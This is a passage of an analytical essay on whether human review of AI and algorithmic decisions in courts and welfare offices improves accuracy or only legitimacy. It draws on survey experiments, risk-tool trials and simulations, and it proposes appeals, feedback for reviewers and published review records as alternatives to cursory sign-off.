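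Each 10-percentage-point increase in a program's error rate lowered its legitimacy by 10.8 points, and on average an overseer raised it by 11.1 points compared with a notice. Adding an overseer therefore raised legitimacy about as much as preventing 10 mistakes in every 100 decisions. Nothing in the stories suggested that the overseer caught any mistakes. Participants may have assumed that the stated error rate was measured before the overseer's checks, which would make their answers more reasonable. But in one printed version of the wording, the overseer is a "privacy professional", who would have no special skill in judging who should get parole.

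The program with an overseer was also rated higher than the human decision-makers, who averaged −8.7. That comparison is unfair to the humans, because the stories about them didn't mention oversight. The low rating for a program with neither safeguard is probably exaggerated too, since those stories stated that the organisation provided no oversight and didn't inform citizens.

For decisions by companies, offering an appeal seems to increase legitimacy more than giving notice does. *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) reports nine surveys in which notices and impact statements didn't generally make algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate. Offering an appeal did help when the outcome was bad, but it couldn't make up for a decision based on race or on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week. In the same researchers' government stories, a notice scored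 much better than no notice, perhaps because the alternative was a government that kept its program secret.

People may also want humans in charge of decisions that concern everyone. Waldman and Martin cite an earlier experiment in which 572 members of a German volunteer panel read, in April 2019, how the EU might divide up its annual budget. In one version politicians decided, in another an AI decided alone, and in the third politicians passed an AI's suggestions. All three versions showed the same pie chart of spending.

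The AI alone scored worst on every measure. It scored 0.35 points out of 5 lower than the politicians, both on whether the process was fair and appropriate and on whether people accepted the decision. The researchers had expected people to think an AI better at reaching the EU's goals, but it scored lower on that too (3.15 against 3.37). When politicians passed the AI's suggestions, ratings on all these measures were no different from ratings for politicians alone.

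But the politicians' approval didn't fully restore people's sense of having a say. When people rated whether citizens could take part in the decision, they scored the mixed arrangement 0.26 points lower than politicians alone, and the AI 0.49 points lower. Even politicians alone averaged only 1.9 out of 5. Giving a human the final word seems to make a process look fair more easily than it makes people feel represented. The panel was unpaid and well educated, so the size of these effects may differ among the wider public.

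### Whether the human catches mistakes

A reviewer can improve on an AI's recommendations only by knowing something the AI doesn't or by weighing the same facts better. *Man and machine* sets this out for judges who use risk tools. The tool uses recorded facts, such as the defendant's age, charges and past convictions. The judge sees these and unrecorded facts, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. But irrelevant things, such as the defendant's manner or her own tiredness, can also sway her. She improves on the tool's recommendations if the unrecorded facts help her more than the irrelevant things mislead her.

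It is hard for a judge to improve on a tool's recommendations by overriding them. Suppose a tool recommends release or detention for 1,000 defendants and gets 200 of them wrong, and a judge overrides it in 150 cases. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If she chose the 150 cases at random, she would correct about 30 mistakes and create 120, which leaves 290 wrong decisions instead of 200. She breaks even only if the tool was wrong in half of the cases she overrides. It is wrong in only a fifth of all cases, so she has to pick out its mistakes two and a half times as often as she would by chance. If she never overrides the tool, she adds no mistakes, but all 200 of the tool's mistakes remain.

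Reviewers can fail by deferring to the recommendation they are supposed to check. Wang and colleagues cite research on this by Green and by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also study selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what one already believes.

*Man and machine* reports the best evidence from real courts, the first randomised trial of a risk tool (the PSA). Judges received the PSA's recommendation in some of the 1,891 cases and followed it 70% of the time. Yet they wrongly detained and wrongly released people about as often with the tool as without it, whatever the defendant's race or gender.

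Judges followed 70% of recommendations, but this doesn't show that they deferred to the tool, because they might have made most of those decisions anyway. If they would have agreed with it in 65% of cases without seeing it, it changed only about one decision in twenty, too few to expect much effect. The trial could also have missed a small effect. By a rough calculation, it could easily have missed a change of four percentage points in the error rates.

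Other studies suggest that judges use these tools less than critics fear. In Virginia, where a tool identified low-risk offenders who could be kept out of prison, judges often overrode it, and its influence fell over time. In a laboratory experiment, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. *Man and machine* finds no sign that judges rely on the tools too much, and concludes that the tools have had modest effects at most. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found fewer people in prison where courts used such tools, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

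Judges may override a tool badly. In Virginia, the people whom judges sentenced more harshly than the tool advised were more likely to be Black. Judges' leniency also depended on people's age, marital status and employment. *Man and machine* suggests that prejudice may explain the difference by race. If so, Black defendants would sometimes have been better off if the judge had followed the advice, and the Black liberals whom the hybrid court only partly reassured had good reason to be wary.

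A study of 62 American judges found that a minority made better bail decisions than the algorithm. Both these judges and those who did worse used information that the algorithm lacked. The judges who did better were much less likely to release defendants with violent charges or aggravating circumstances in their files. Those who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, although this does little to predict whether someone will cause trouble before trial.

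In another experiment, people who received an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people who didn't, but worse ones than the algorithm alone. Both supporters and critics of human review can therefore cite this result. A welfare office that replaces officials with an AI and then hires a few of them back to check it is adding human review to an algorithm, which made predictions worse in this experiment.

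The evidence on judges may also not apply to welfare offices. Judges decided bail long before they had risk scores, and they have their own habits, high status and secure jobs. A clerk hired to check an AI's refusals starts from the AI's answer, may have hundreds of files to get through, and may have to explain each disagreement to a manager. Research on automation outside the courts suggests that workload affects how much people rely on it. So judges may rely too little on a tool while clerks rely too much on one.

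### When approval and protection come apart

Sele and Chugunova found that putting a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. A government could therefore win people over to an AI system by adding a reviewer who makes its decisions worse, or one who makes no difference. The second case is closer to human-washing.

As with human-washing, how much this matters depends on the tool. Judges who ignored the error-prone PSA may have been protecting defendants, but more is lost by keeping a judge when the tool is better. In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation using American bail data, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges in that data released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk.

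If those figures are anywhere near right, a court that kept judges in charge because the public prefers it would hold many people in jail unnecessarily. Those people might still want a judge, just as job seekers wanted human recruiters even when the recruiters were no more accurate than the AI. But the figures come from a simulation, and in a working court defendants, lawyers and police would adapt to the algorithm.

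Defenders of human oversight can reply that it makes someone accountable for decisions, in addition to catching mistakes. If an official refuses a claim, a tribunal can ask her why, and she can lose her job if she had no good reason, whereas nobody can discipline an AI. This is a good argument when the person who answers for a decision could have made a different one. But a clerk who has a minute per file and is told to follow the system would take the blame for her managers' choices.

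The law can hold an office liable for its AI's mistakes, so accountability doesn't require someone to review every file. After Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, accountability came from an inquiry and the courts. The AI Act's oversight duties are closer to this kind of accountability than to a rule that someone must sign every decision.

### Appeals and better reviewers

Another reply is that the people affected are often the best at finding mistakes. Suppose an AI refuses 300 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If officials checked 70 refusals at random, they would find about 23 wrong ones. But if half of those wrongly refused and a tenth of the others appealed, officials would get 70 appeals, 50 of them from people wrongly refused. Even if they granted every appeal without checking, they would correct 50 mistakes and create 20.

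Appeals work this way because claimants have information that the AI lacks. A Robodebt recipient knew which months she had worked, but the averaged figures didn't show this. The rights in the GDPR and the new British rules may therefore protect people better than a supervisor watching a screen, provided that claimants learn how the office decided and have a realistic chance to answer. Participants in Martin and Waldman's study thought bad outcomes more legitimate when there was an appeal, so appeals may both protect people and make them more willing to accept decisions.

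Appeals don't help people who are too ill, frightened or tired to make them. If the people least able to appeal also suffer the most mistakes, as seems likely with disability benefits, officials who judge the system by its appeals will think it more accurate than it is. No one will appeal against a mistake in their own favour either, such as the release of a dangerous defendant. The office therefore still needs to do some checking itself. An official could at least measure how often the AI goes wrong by reviewing a random sample of cases each month.

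Offices could also improve their reviewers' judgment by giving them feedback on their decisions. In one laboratory study, untrained people predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk tool when they learned after each prediction whether they had been right. In similar studies without that feedback, people did considerably worse. Reviewers rarely get such feedback at work, and bail judges can never find out whether they were right about the people they jail. Welfare offices can provide it more easily, because an official can reopen a sample of refused claims, establish the facts and tell the reviewer which ones she got wrong.

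Offices could also choose who reviews which cases. One analysis of bail decisions estimated that at least a fifth of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only where judges made such mistakes gave clearly better results than leaving every decision to judges. Replacing judges in all cases gave better or worse results depending on how one weighed crime against detention. This suggests leaving cases to people where they have been shown to do better, rather than giving every file the same cursory review.

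A simpler change would be to have the reviewer write down her own decision before she sees the AI's. She couldn't just go along with it, and the office could compare the two records to learn which was right more often. This would take as long as deciding without an AI, so offices would have time to do it only for a sample of cases or the most serious ones.

The main obstacle to all of these changes is their expense, and an office that already has public approval has little reason to pay for them. If the law made the office publish its review records, people could see how careful its reviews are. The two most useful figures would be how often reviewers overturn the AI's decisions and how often they are right to do so. If a reviewer overturns only one refusal in 10,000, either the AI is very accurate or she isn't checking its decisions. Re-examining a few hundred of the refusals she upheld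 would show which is true.
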